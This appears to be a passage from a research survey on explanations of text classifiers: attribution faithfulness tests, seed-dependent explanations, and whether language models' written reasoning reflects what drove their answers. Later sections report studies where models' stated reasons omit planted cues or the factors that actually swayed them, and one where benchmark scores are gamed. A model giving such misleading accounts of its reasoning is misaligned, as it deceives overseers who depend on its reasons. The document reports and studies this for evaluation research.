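Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, turn the distinction between emulation and discovery into a formal framework. It has three functions of an input x:

- f(x) is the true label.
- g(x) is the model's prediction.
- z(x) is 1 if f(x) and g(x) differ, which means the model has made an error, and 0 if they match.

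Chen and colleagues measure a person's understanding of each function by how often the person's approximation of it is correct. To test understanding of g, for example, a researcher can hide the model's prediction and ask the person to guess it. People need different kinds of understanding. A doctor mainly wants the right diagnosis, which is f, while an auditor wants to know about g and z. Chen and colleagues sorted 32 earlier experiments by function and found that every quantitative measure of people's understanding fit within the three.

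An explanation in this framework is derived from g alone. This includes attributions and counterfactuals, which are calculated from the model without using the true label. Separately, people may have intuitions about the task, such as which features matter, and these may be wrong.

Chen and colleagues prove that an explanation derived from g alone can improve a person's understanding of g if they haven't seen the prediction. They also prove that once the person has seen it, such an explanation cannot further improve their understanding of f or z unless they have some intuition about the task. So in a discovery task, a person without such intuition who works with the model cannot do better than the model alone.

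Once the model and the input are fixed, the explanation contains no additional information about the true label. The framework also assumes that the prediction is the best guess the model can provide. Somebody who knows nothing about the task can therefore do no better than accept every prediction. This result follows mostly from the definitions, but they match how common explanation methods operate.

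Chen and colleagues illustrate the result with an alien who knows no human language and has to sort texts by topic. An explanation highlights "basketball" in a text that the model has classified as sport. The alien can learn that the model associates this string of symbols with that category, and so predict how the model will classify other texts, but cannot tell from the highlight whether the text is about sport.

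*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) reaches a similar result from the opposite extreme. It considers an ideal reasoner who knows exactly how inputs relate to true labels and draws every possible conclusion. An explanation calculated from the input and the prediction adds nothing for this reasoner, who already has both. Real people are somewhere between the ideal reasoner and the alien. They know something about the task but overlook much of the information they have, so an explanation can help by directing their attention to it.

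That help depends on how good their intuitions are. Chen and colleagues suggest that people might see "Chicago" highlighted in a hotel review, judge the word irrelevant, and suspect that the prediction is wrong. But the researchers also use "Chicago" as an example of a real pattern that people find counterintuitive. In this dataset, anyone who dismissed predictions because of that word would often dismiss correct ones.

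The record of explanations in practice is poor. Guo and colleagues cite an analysis that pooled 370 results from 106 experiments on people making decisions with AI help. Providing explanations did not significantly improve the decisions. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) describes a group of studies in which explanations did improve on people's unaided performance, but never beyond what the AI achieved alone. Since the AI was much better than the people in those studies, the explanations may just have persuaded them to follow it. (The paper also mentions some studies in which people and AI together did better than either alone.)

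Even when an explanation improves people's accuracy, its content may have little to do with the improvement. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on fake hotel reviews and found that highlighting words chosen by an attribution method raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points, while highlighting random words raised it by 7.

### An experiment on income predictions

Chen and colleagues studied how intuitions affect people's response to explanations by recruiting 242 people online to guess whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each profile gave only age and education, and described either a person in their mid-twenties with a master's degree or a person in their late forties who had left education after middle school. Participants also saw a prediction and a highlight on the feature that supposedly mattered most to it. The researchers used no real model, so they could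 pair any prediction with any highlight.

For 106 of the participants, the researchers replaced "age" and "education" with "feature A" and "feature B", to remove any intuitions about them. The other 136 saw the real names and, before starting, answered questions about what determines income. Of these, 70 believed that income rises with both age and education, and that education matters more.

Those 70 people each saw eight profiles, two for every combination of highlight and prediction:

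| Highlighted feature | Prediction | Agreed with the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Education | High income for the master's degree, low for middle school | 91% |
| Age | The same predictions as above | 84% |
| Age | Low income for the younger person, high for the older | 25% |
| Education | Low income for the master's degree, high for middle school | 22% |

Only the top two rows isolate the effect of the explanation, because they have the same predictions with different highlights. Agreement was 7 percentage points higher when the highlight fitted participants' belief that education matters more (p = 0.017), and most of that difference came from the younger profiles. Agreement was much lower in the bottom two rows, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this might have happened without any highlights, because those predictions contradict what participants would have guessed.

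Chen and colleagues also report that people who saw anonymous features agreed with the predictions more often than people who saw the real names (71% versus 54%). This would support their view that people without intuitions fall back on the model. However, the appendix breaks down the anonymous group's agreement by type of profile, and those figures average only about 45%, which would reverse the result. The finding is weak evidence while the two sets of figures conflict.

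The experiment indicates that people accept a prediction more readily when the explanation matches what they already believe. It does not test the theorems directly, and Chen and colleagues don't present it as doing so. It measured agreement with the predictions, and because the profiles were invented, nobody could check whether participants were right to agree. The finding is still a reason for caution with offensiveness. The highlight on "Your generation" might make the output more convincing to A and less convincing to B, without either of them knowing any more about whether it was right.

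### One true label per annotator

Chen and colleagues assume that each input has a single true label. We can extend their setup to subjective labels by replacing f with a separate function fᵢ for each annotator i, where fᵢ(x) is the label that this person would give after careful thought. Each annotator then has an error indicator zᵢ(x), which is 1 if fᵢ(x) differs from g(x) and 0 otherwise.

For the invented comment, g(x) is "offensive". For A, B and C, fᵢ(x) is also "offensive", so the classifier is correct for them and their error indicators are 0. For D and E, fᵢ(x) is "not offensive", so the same output is wrong for them and their error indicators are 1.

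There is still only one g, so the theorem about understanding the model applies unchanged. An attribution can help D understand the classifier as much as it can help A, even though they disagree about the comment.

D already knows D's own opinion and can see the output, so D needs no explanation to tell that the output is wrong by D's standard. But E's opinion is a fact that D can be mistaken about, so predicting it is a discovery task for D even though the label comes from human judgement. The useful intuitions for this task are about people. If a moderator knows that D regards teasing between generations as harmless, an attribution to "Your generation" would be a reason to expect D to reject the output. A moderator who knew nothing about D could not draw that conclusion from the attribution.

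We can return to a single f by defining the true label as the majority label. The output is then correct, but only relative to the panel. If the project had recruited only A, D and E, the majority would have chosen "not offensive", and the same output would count as an error. A researcher testing whether explanations help people spot a classifier's mistakes therefore has to decide what counts as a mistake. Chen and colleagues list one such study, on online toxicity, which reported that attributions did not help. Guo and colleagues state that their method needs a definable true state of the world that the decision-maker is uncertain about. The majority vote of a named panel meets this requirement, but if the label is fully subjective, a comment's offensiveness apart from anyone's view of it does not.

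Separate functions also show how an attribution can help someone who agrees with the output. A and B gave the invented comment the same label, but they might disagree about "Some people want everything for free." If A objected to the generalisation about an age group, A would probably find this version harmless, while B would still object to the accusation of greed. Suppose the classifier also labels it "not offensive". An accurate attribution to "Your generation" would have given B a clue that this might happen, because it didn't match B's reasons. The original output couldn't have given B that clue, since it matched B's own label.

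The original framework also treats f as fixed, whatever anybody comes to understand about it, but an annotator's judgement can change. Suppose D sees the attribution, reconsiders "Your generation" and decides that the comment is offensive. D's error indicator falls from 1 to 0, although the classifier has not changed. An experiment that measured only agreement with the model could not show whether D had noticed something new in the comment or had deferred to the model.

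## Whether an explanation can be faithful when no label is correct

Suppose a project labelled every comment by tossing a coin. No label would be correct or have a reason behind it. A large network could still memorise the labels, since Akhavan Rahnama notes that networks can learn even random ones. An attribution could then describe how the network computed its outputs accurately or inaccurately, so faithfulness does not depend on whether the labels are correct, or even on whether they could be.

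For some simple models, researchers can work out the right answer exactly. A logistic regression multiplies each feature of the input, such as the number of times a word occurs, by a learned weight. It adds up the products to get the log-odds of a category, which convert directly into a probability. Akhavan Rahnama favours using these products to test attributions. If "generation" occurs once and has a weight of 0.8, it contributes 0.8 to the log-odds of "offensive", whatever D and E think of the comment. (A method that passes this test may still fail on a large network, where nobody can read off the contributions.)

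Even when correct labels exist, they are the wrong standard for judging whether an explanation is faithful to the model. Researchers sometimes generate artificial data so that they know which features determine the label, then check attributions against those features. Akhavan Rahnama objects that the model may have learned something else. In one such dataset, a feature played no part in generating the labels of a group of examples, but the model used it to separate that group from its neighbours. An attribution that credited the feature would describe the model accurately but would be counted as an error when checked against how the labels were generated.

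### Two deletion tests

Large networks need an indirect test, usually one that deletes words. *ERASER* (2019), a collection of datasets and measures for evaluating explanations of text models, gives two formulas:

comprehensiveness = m(x)ⱼ − m(x∖r)ⱼ

sufficiency = m(x)ⱼ − m(r)ⱼ

Here x is the whole input, r is the words the explanation picks out, and x∖r is the input without those words. The model m gives each category a probability, and j is the category it predicts for the whole input. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the probability of j after deleting the words in r, and sufficiency is the drop after deleting everything else. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Some papers reverse the sign of sufficiency so that a higher score is better.

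For the invented comment, the explanation picks out "Your generation" and the classifier gives these outputs:

| Input | Probability of "offensive" |
|---|---|
| "Your generation wants everything for free." | 0.62 |
| "wants everything for free" | 0.30 |
| "Your generation" | 0.55 |

Comprehensiveness is 0.62 − 0.30 = 0.32, and sufficiency is 0.62 − 0.55 = 0.07. The two words account for much of the output and nearly reproduce it on their own.

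The same three outputs also test annotator B's reasons, because B marked exactly the words that A left unmarked. B's words have a comprehensiveness of 0.07 and a sufficiency of 0.32, so A's words explain this classifier much better than B's do. That doesn't make A a better judge of the comment, because neither formula uses the true label, the majority label or anyone's vote.

An attribution gives scores, so a tester has to decide how many words to delete. *ERASER* uses the average number of words that people marked in the dataset, so human rationales affect how many words are deleted but not which ones. *ERASER* also offers a version that deletes the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and averages the drops. This version suits long documents better than short comments, because 1%, 5% and 10% of a six-word comment are each less than one word.

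The soft versions avoid choosing a cut-off. Muscato and colleagues use a method by Zhao and Aletras that disturbs every word at random, by an amount that depends on its score. Leaving aside any rescaling, the formulas are:

soft comprehensiveness = m(x)ⱼ − m(x⁻)ⱼ

soft sufficiency = m(x)ⱼ − m(x⁺)ⱼ

The words with the highest scores are damaged most in x⁻ and least in x⁺. These formulas don't contain the true label either.

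### Problems with deletion

*ERASER* describes the best way to measure faithfulness as an open question, and later work has found several faults in deletion tests. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, applied these tests to words that people had marked, including words in the Wikipedia comments that Wulczyn and colleagues collected. One comment contained two insults, but the annotator had marked only one. Deleting the marked insult lowered the classifier's probability of "attack" by only 0.001, because the other insult was still there. A word can matter a great deal to a prediction and still have a comprehensiveness near zero if another word is enough to produce the same prediction.

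Harmless comments cause a different problem. The annotators had to highlight personal attacks, so they marked nothing in "makes sense . have a good one ." The classifier also predicts "no attack" when it receives no text. Deleting every word therefore barely changed the output, and the empty explanation scored as almost perfectly sufficient. Explanations of "not offensive" may often have this problem, since a comment can be inoffensive without containing any word that makes it so.

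Carton and colleagues propose comparing each drop with the null difference, which is the drop from the whole input to an empty one. They divide comprehensiveness by the null difference and redefine sufficiency as the share of the null difference that the chosen words preserve. They limit both scores to between 0 and 1, where 1 is best.

Suppose the classifier in the invented example gives an empty comment a 0.25 probability of "offensive". The null difference is then 0.37, and "Your generation" scores 0.86 for comprehensiveness and 0.81 for sufficiency. If an empty comment gets 0.58 instead, the null difference is 0.04, and the scores for the same two words come out as 8 and −0.75, which the limits cut to 1 and 0. The correction is therefore unreliable when the classifier's outputs for the comment and for an empty one are close, which can easily happen when a contested comment gets a middling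 probability.

Testers can also disagree about whether a low score counts against the explanation. In one of Carton and colleagues' examples, a man "sits" on a couch in one sentence and is "laying" down in the next. Those two words are enough for a person to see the contradiction, but the model's probability fell almost to zero when it received only those words. Carton and colleagues consider the low score misleading because the words ought to be sufficient. But the score may describe the model accurately, since the model evidently needed more than those words.

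Akhavan Rahnama adds that the choice of replacement for deleted features can change which explanation method ranks best, and that nobody has established how large a drop must be to show that an explanation is faithful. Researchers can retrain the model on altered inputs so that these inputs are no longer unlike its training data, but then they are testing an explanation of the original model on a different model.

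Tests of faithfulness can also be gamed. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) adds a procedure that detects when a test has removed part of an input and changes the model's output only in those cases. On a dataset of medical trial reports, this raised the comprehensiveness score of one type of explanation from 0.13 to 0.61, and that of randomly chosen words from 0.05 to 0.65. The model's performance on the task did not change.

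These faults make a single score weak evidence of faithfulness, especially if the model's builder wants it to score well. None of these faults comes from the lack of a correct label, and most would arise just as easily with a classifier that sorted texts by language.

### The votes that training throws away

Subjective labels do create a difficulty of their own, because no faithful explanation of this classifier can show that anybody disagreed. The stored label would have been the same if D and E had voted "offensive" too, so training with the same random choices would have produced exactly the same weights, outputs and attributions.

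For the same reason, the other 0.38 of the probability doesn't represent D and E. Some attributions also give negative scores to words that lowered the probability of "offensive". These scores reflect only which words the classifier associates with comments that most annotators found harmless, and D may have had a completely different reason for disagreeing.

Training on label distributions would let the two votes affect the weights, but it would not necessarily make explanations more faithful. Muscato and colleagues compared versions of a hate speech classifier whose explanations came from its attention weights, which govern how much it draws on each word. In one pair, the first version learned from majority labels and the words most annotators marked, and the second learned from the full distribution of labels and marks. They measured the distance between each version's predicted probabilities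 and the distribution of annotators' votes, where 0 means the two are identical.

| Dataset and training | Distance from votes | Comprehensiveness | Soft comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, majority | 0.180 | 0.417 | 0.442 |
| English, full spread | 0.118 | 0.332 | 0.417 |
| Portuguese, majority | 0.061 | 0.454 | 0.430 |
| Portuguese, full spread | 0.049 | 0.142 | 0.554 |

The second version matched the votes better in both languages, but its comprehensiveness fell. On the Portuguese data, scores on the ordinary and soft tests moved in opposite directions. Other versions in the study gave different patterns. Muscato and colleagues trained with a fixed random seed, so it is hard to tell how much of any difference was due to chance.

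### The same accuracy with different explanations

A random seed is a number that determines the random choices in training. Changing it can change a classifier's explanations considerably, even if its accuracy stays almost the same. Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues studied this in *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2024, translated from a 2023 French paper). They took CamemBERT, a French language model with 110 million weights, and trained it 200 times to classify press articles as news or opinion, using the same 8,000 articles and changing only the seed. The seed set the starting weights of the final layers, the order of the articles, and which units the training procedure temporarily switched off.

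They then looked for equivalent models, meaning models whose accuracy does not differ significantly. For the best accuracy a and the worst accuracy b in a group, they calculated:

z = |a − b| / √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the average of a and b, and n is the number of test articles. The group counts as equivalent if z is no more than 1.96. The 100 most accurate models scored between 95.4% and 96.6% on 1,000 articles, which gives a z of about 1.94. A larger test set could have separated the best of them from the worst, so equivalence depends partly on the size of the test set.

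Bogaert and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation to score each word in two short news texts, then compared the scores across models. Identical explanations would have a correlation of 1, and unrelated ones a correlation of 0. The correlation was between 0.12 and 0.18 for one text and between 0.34 and 0.47 for the other, depending on the group of models. On a passage about a parliamentary motion, two of the models emphasised punctuation, conjunctions and quotation marks, while a third emphasised the words for "parties", "government" and "European Union". All three classified the passage correctly.

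Bogaert and Standaert (2024), in *A Question on the Explainability of Large Language Models*, compared signal and noise in the word scores from 100 equivalent models. The signal was how much the average score across models varied from word to word, and the noise was how much a word's score varied from model to model. The signal was only about a quarter of the noise. By that measure, averaging the explanations of about four models would only make the signal equal to the remaining noise.

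However, this kind of ratio can miss changes in how models rank words. If two models swap their scores for a word, the average and the variation stay the same, even though the models may now rank the words differently. In *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert therefore recommend correlating each explanation with the average of the other explanations.

### A hundred models and 42 readers

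Bogaert, Escouflaire and colleagues (2026) used this measure to compare models with people in *Explanation Variability in Text Classification*, which *Computational Linguistics* accepted in March 2026. They again trained CamemBERT on 8,000 French articles, half news and half opinion. They used 100 seeds and describe all the resulting models as equivalent but, unlike the earlier study, don't report selecting them for similar accuracy.

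The readers were 26 journalism students and 16 people recruited through social networks. They read the openings of press articles, each 69 to 129 tokens long, and decided whether each came from a news or an opinion article. They then highlighted the words they based their decision on, using three colours to mark them as slightly important, important or very important. The researchers scored these levels as 0.33, 0.66 and 1, and unmarked words as 0.

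The students had first read 60 excerpts and classified only 16 unanimously. The researchers randomly chose five news and five opinion excerpts from those 16 and showed them to the other 16 readers. So the comparison leaves out the 44 excerpts on which the students disagreed, which would be the most useful for studying subjective labels.

For each excerpt, the researchers correlated one model's word scores with the average scores of all the other models. They repeated this for every model and averaged the results, then did the same with the readers. They used only explanations of the publisher's label, "news" or "opinion". These correlations look higher than those in the 2024 study partly because averaging removes noise. If every pair of explanations had a correlation of 0.25, each explanation would correlate at about 0.5 with the average of many others.

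The models agreed fairly well when the measure covered all the words. Their similarity levelled off between 0.6 and 0.8 for news and between 0.4 and 0.5 for opinion. Readers, by contrast, were slightly more consistent on opinion than on news. Bogaert and colleagues suggest that opinion writing gives people clearer stylistic cues, whereas news tends to be neutral.

When the measure covered only the most important word in each explanation, similarity fell for both groups, but much more for the models. This matters because people often look only at the strongest highlights. The comparison is slightly imperfect because a reader could mark several words as "very important", while a model almost always has a single highest score. To adjust for this, the researchers treated each of a reader's top words in turn as the top one and averaged the results.

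Overall, the readers agreed with each other more than the models did about the top word, but the models tended to agree more about the whole text, so models' explanations are not simply more variable than people's.

Readers and models also emphasised different parts of the text. In a news excerpt, readers mostly marked sources, dates and figures, while the models gave more weight to quotation marks and the verb "comments". In an opinion excerpt, readers marked judgemental verbs such as "mock", while the models emphasised connecting words such as "when", "however" and "because".

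Readers chose from four levels of importance, whereas the models' scores were continuous. Bogaert and colleagues therefore sorted the models' scores into four levels, either at equal intervals or so that each level contained as many words as the readers had given it. Both methods made agreement among the models look more like agreement among the readers. *Explanation Sensitivity to the Training Randomness in Text Classification Transformers* (Bogaert, 2025), a thesis on the same experiment, reports that the second method left no significant difference between the models and the readers on five of the ten excerpts.

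Bogaert and colleagues warn that coarser scores produce more ties, which can raise a correlation without any real increase in similarity. For example, if two models gave the same word scores of 0.76 and 0.99, both scores would fall in the top level, although neither model has changed.

### When models split and readers don't

The experiment also compared the labels themselves. All 100 models agreed on eight of the ten excerpts. Three excerpts stand out:

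| Excerpt | Readers choosing opinion | Readers choosing news | Models choosing opinion | Models choosing news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News 2 | 6 | 34 | 0 | 100 |
| Opinion 2 | 42 | 0 | 43 | 57 |
| Opinion 3 | 40 | 1 | 96 | 4 |

(The researchers left out readers who hadn't highlighted anything.)

Every reader classified Opinion 2 as opinion, but 57 of the models classified it as news. Those 57 put a lot of weight on its quotation, particularly the verb "authorises". The other 43 emphasised "raison" (part of a French phrase meaning "to be right to"), which readers also considered the most important word. The readers' explanations were unusually similar, at 0.62. Bogaert notes that readers' explanations agreed most on Opinion 2 and Opinion 3, the two excerpts that divided the models.

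News 2 shows the reverse. The 26 students had been unanimous, so all six readers who chose "opinion" must have been among the 16 recruited later. More than a third of that group disagreed with the students, while none of the models did.

These two excerpts suggest that disagreement between models can't stand in for the dissent that majority labels leave out. The models learned from one label per article, the publisher's classification, and differed only in random choices during training. Nothing in that process represents people who read the articles differently. *Label and Explanation Variation in LLM-Based Annotation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about groups of language models that judge textual entailment. Their labels can be spread in much the same way as people's, but the models disagree in different ways than people do.

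The publishers' labels also limit what the experiment can show about subjectivity. They gave each excerpt a correct answer of a kind, and most readers agreed with it. The models' explanations still varied, so explanations can vary even when the labels aren't contested. It remains unknown whether contested labels make them vary more.

### What makes explanations stable

Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, investigated other possible causes. They first trained models to distinguish ten-word sentences containing "John" from those containing "James". The models made no mistakes, and their explanations were almost identical across seeds, with nearly all the weight on the name. Shuffling the words reduced the similarity only slightly.

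The researchers then replaced "James" with a random word, so that only the absence of "John" identified the second category. The models still made no mistakes, but the similarity of their explanations for that category fell to about 0.7. Layer-wise relevance propagation can score only words that are present, and no word in that category's sentences was a reason for the label.

"Not offensive" resembles that category, because D and E had nothing to mark in the invented comment, and a classifier that agreed with them might also have no particular word to rely on. If the result holds beyond these artificial sentences, explanations of "not offensive" should vary more with the seed than explanations of "offensive". That would be a problem for a moderator who wanted to know why a classifier had let a comment through.

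Loncour and colleagues also found more stable explanations for models that separated astrophysics abstracts from mathematics abstracts than for models that separated news from opinion. They suggest that the two fields have more distinctive vocabularies. But the abstracts were in English and less than half as long as the French news and opinion articles, so language or length might explain the difference. *Explainability and machine learning (for text)*, a master's thesis, concludes that the difficulty of a task is not linked to the stability of its explanations, so it would be premature to blame unstable explanations on a hard task.

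How much explanations vary also depends on how the model is trained. In experiments by Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert, explanations varied much less when the researchers trained only CamemBERT's final layers. In one short text, the seven most important words for each of 100 such models came from the same ten words. When the researchers trained all the weights, most words in the text appeared in at least one model's top seven.

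### Faithful to one model

An explanation that changes with the seed can still be faithful, because a different seed produces different weights and so a different model. If one model relies on quotation marks and another on the names of political parties, accurate explanations of the two should differ. Sundararajan and colleagues require identical attributions for models that give the same output for every possible input, but models trained with different seeds rarely meet that condition. They are about equally accurate and may agree on a particular text, but they disagree on others, such as Opinion 2.

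Some of the variation may still come from the explanation method. Layer-wise relevance propagation always gives the same scores for the same model and input, so it adds no randomness, but its scores can still be inaccurate. Bogaert and colleagues suggest that scoring each word separately may be too simple for models that also use combinations of words, and that this mismatch may make explanations more sensitive to the seed.

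A deletion test could help separate the two causes. Suppose a classifier trained with another seed also gives the invented comment 0.62, but its attribution favours "for free". If deleting "for free" sharply lowers this classifier's output but hardly affects the original's, the attributions reflect a real difference between the models. If the deletion affects both outputs in the same way, at least one of the attributions is probably misleading.

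How useful a faithful explanation is depends on what the user needs to know. A company may run only one classifier, and someone whose comment it flagged may want to know which words to change. An accurate attribution to "Your generation" answers that question, even though the answer would be different for a classifier trained with another seed. An accurate attribution also helps an engineer who wants to find out why this particular classifier made a mistake.

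A researcher who wants to know which words in the comment are associated with the label "offensive" in the training data needs more than one model. Suppose the researcher trains ten equivalent classifiers and all of them label the comment "offensive", but six rely mainly on "Your generation" and four on "for free". Publishing only one classifier's attribution would make an accident of training look like a finding about the data. Bogaert and colleagues argue for describing the whole distribution of explanations, because choosing one may be arbitrary. An average is easier to read, but here it would split the credit between the two phrases and might not describe any of the ten classifiers accurately.

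Another option is a simpler model whose training always leads to the same weights. Bogaert and colleagues tried a logistic regression with 19 features, such as the proportion of adjectives and the use of the first person. Its explanations didn't vary, but it classified only 88.9% of the articles correctly, compared with up to 96.6% for CamemBERT. On articles from a different newspaper, the gap widened to 76.8% against 90.5%. The explanations were also stable partly because the researchers chose the features, and a different list could have led to different explanations.

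Retraining the company's classifier on the same majority labels with more random seeds would not help explain why people find the comment offensive. The main highlight may move from "Your generation" to "for free", but the five annotators' reasons will not have changed.

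## Reasons that language models write for their own judgements

An attribution can only divide credit among the six words of the invented comment. A language model that labels the comment "offensive" can also write a reason: "This treats a whole age group as greedy. Many young readers would feel insulted, and nothing suggests the writer was joking." The reason covers a norm, an audience and the writer's intent, none of which the comment states.

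A language model generates its reason word by word, like any other text, and nothing guarantees that the reason reflects the computation that produced the label. Integrated Gradients scores must add up to a total determined by the model's output, but a written reason has no such constraint.

Asking a model to write its reasoning before its answer, a method called chain of thought, does not guarantee that the two are connected either. The reasoning may shape the answer, but the answer may also be fixed before the model writes any reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) calls this a pre-committed answer and counts the reasoning as post-hoc, even though it appears before the answer. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) stress in *FaithCoT-Bench* that nobody can observe a model's internal reasoning directly. Researchers therefore change something and see how the answer and the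 reasons respond.

### Planting a cue

One test adds a cue that might sway the model and checks whether the model admits to it:

1. Ask a question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a cue that points to a different answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switched to the answer the cue suggested.
4. Check whether the reasoning in those cases acknowledges the cue.

Turpin and colleagues made this kind of test well known in 2023, when they showed that a supposed expert's suggestion could change a model's answers without appearing in its reasoning. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a much larger version on 12 reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. The models answered 498 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and the cues changed their answers 10,276 times. A language model acting as judge classified the reasoning as acknowledging the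 cue in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

Young also scored the switches with a set of keyword rules, backed by a panel of three other models for unclear cases. The two methods often disagreed:

| Cue | Acknowledged, according to the judge | Acknowledged, according to the keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
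| A professor supposedly believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The answer appears in data attached to the question | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap for the professor cue probably arises because the keyword rules accepted any mention of the professor, while the judge had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion. The cue's wording also affects the rates. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, but a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and others, which used less explicit cues, had found 39%. Comparisons within one study are safer. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 described a cue's influence 59% of the time, against 7% for a DeepSeek model without the same training in reasoning.

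Users may never see the acknowledgement of a cue. In a rougher count using only keywords, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero, so a moderator who read only that model's final answers would have had no sign that a cue played a part.

Like the deletion tests, this one doesn't need correct labels. Young notes that about 6.7% of the answers in one of the question sets are wrong, which doesn't affect the rates of acknowledgement. The same procedure would work on the invented comment if a tester added a note that another moderator had found it harmless. If the label changed to "not offensive" and the new reason mentioned only the absence of slurs, the reason would have left out the note that changed the label. According to the judge, models acknowledged the two cues closest to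 social pressure least often, which is worrying for tasks where requests often show the user's own opinion.

Passing this test shows only that the model's stated reasons include the planted cue. They might still leave out another influence that nobody tested.

### Changing the reasoning

A tester can also interfere with the reasoning itself. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut short the reasoning of Claude models or inserted mistakes into it, and found that the reasoning's effect on the answer varied a lot between tasks. Suppose a model writes four sentences about the invented comment and concludes that it is offensive. If it gives the same label after only the first sentence, the other three did not determine the label. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites recent work on "performative" reasoning, in which a model keeps writing long after its answer is fixed.

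When an answer is unchanged, the model may have ignored its reasoning, or it may have had a strong view that the reasoning happened to support. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that models mostly gave the same answer with and without reasoning when their initial belief was strong, but that unfaithful reasoning was more common when that belief was weak. A tester who treats every unchanged answer as unfaithful will therefore often flag the wrong cases.

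The best evidence that written reasoning affects models' value judgements comes from *MoReBench* (2025), a test of moral reasoning. The researchers replaced models' reasoning with reasoning by human experts. Models changed their choice 80.7% to 92.3% of the time when the new reasoning argued for the opposite course of action, and 1.3% to 9.3% of the time when it supported their original choice. *MoReBench* concludes that chain of thought is likely to be faithful in this setting.

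That conclusion is too strong. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes faithful reasoning as a path from the prompt to the reasoning to the answer. The experiment shows that the reasoning can affect the answer, but not that the model's own reasoning came from the considerations it mentions. A model could favor one option because of something it never writes down, write an argument for that option, and then follow the argument. Such a model would also follow an expert's argument for the other option.

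### Changing what the reason refers to

If a model's reason mentions a feature of the input, a tester can change that feature to check whether it influenced the judgement as claimed. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two candidates for a nursing job. GPT-3.5 preferred a 26-year-old woman to a 54-year-old man in 74% of 100 trials, and its explanations mentioned age, traits and skills. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, it preferred the woman, now the older candidate, 70% of the time, yet its explanations never mentioned gender.

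Their method compares two numbers for each concept in a question, such as the candidates' ages:

- The causal effect is the average distance between the model's answer probabilities for the original question and for versions in which only that concept differs. The distance measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the probabilities are identical.
- The explanation-implied effect is the share of the model's explanations that present the concept as an influence.

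Faithfulness is the correlation, across concepts, between how much a concept matters to the model's judgement and how often the model's explanations mention it. It is high if the explanations usually mention the concepts that matter and leave out those that don't.

One question that Matton and colleagues gave GPT-4o concerns a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with measurements while the rich man checks the oven, and the model has to say who is "generally incompetent". GPT-4o almost always answered that this was undetermined, and its explanations always cited what the men were doing. Those activities had an effect of only 0.03, compared with 0.64 for the men's wealth, which the explanations never presented as an influence. Without the information about wealth, GPT-4o often chose the man who asked for help. Matton and colleagues suspect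 that safety training makes the model decline to judge when a question mentions social status. Declining may well be the right answer, but the stated reason would still be unfaithful.

On 30 such questions about social bias, the faithfulness scores were 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. On 30 medical questions, they were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34, in the same order. The uncertainty ranges are wide and overlap, so the ranking of the models is unreliable. The method also depends on another language model to rewrite the questions and interpret the explanations.

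Models sometimes cite missing information as a reason for their judgements. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, asked small models factual questions with several candidate answers, each with a short profile. If a model said it rejected a candidate because the profile gave no date of death, for example, Rastogi added a sentence giving one and asked again. For comparison, Rastogi also tried adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length to the same profile.

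In the three main models, adding the relevant sentence to the rejected candidate's profile made the model switch to that candidate more often than adding the irrelevant one did. When only one of the two sentences had this effect, it was the relevant one about 3.6 times as often. The difference was not significant when the same models chose among six candidates instead of four, or in a test of three other models. The irrelevant sentence also had more effect in the rejected candidate's profile than in the profile of a candidate the model hadn't mentioned. Without the irrelevant sentence as a control, a tester could easily have attributed to the stated reason a change that almost any added sentence might have caused.

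The same idea could be tried on judgements of offensiveness. If a model labels the invented comment harmless because nothing shows intent to insult, a tester could add evidence of intent and, in a separate trial, add an irrelevant fact about the writer.

### A plausible case for either label

These tests work equally well on factual and subjective labels, but a reader who has only the written reason will find it much harder to judge whether it is faithful when the label is subjective. In a mathematical proof, a false step may show that the stated reasoning can't be what led to the answer. Shen and colleagues used clues like this in a study where two experts read over 1,000 chains of thought on logic, mathematics, biology and factual questions. The experts looked for signs of unfaithfulness, the most common of which was skipped steps. They judged 52% of the chains that led to wrong answers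 unfaithful, compared with 23% of those that led to correct answers. The experts had to infer these labels from the text, since nobody could check them against what the model had done.

*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) measured faithfulness differently and found no consistent link with correctness, but less faithful answers tended to be more uncertain, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.80. If that also holds for subjective tasks, written reasons may be least reliable on the contested comments where people most want them.

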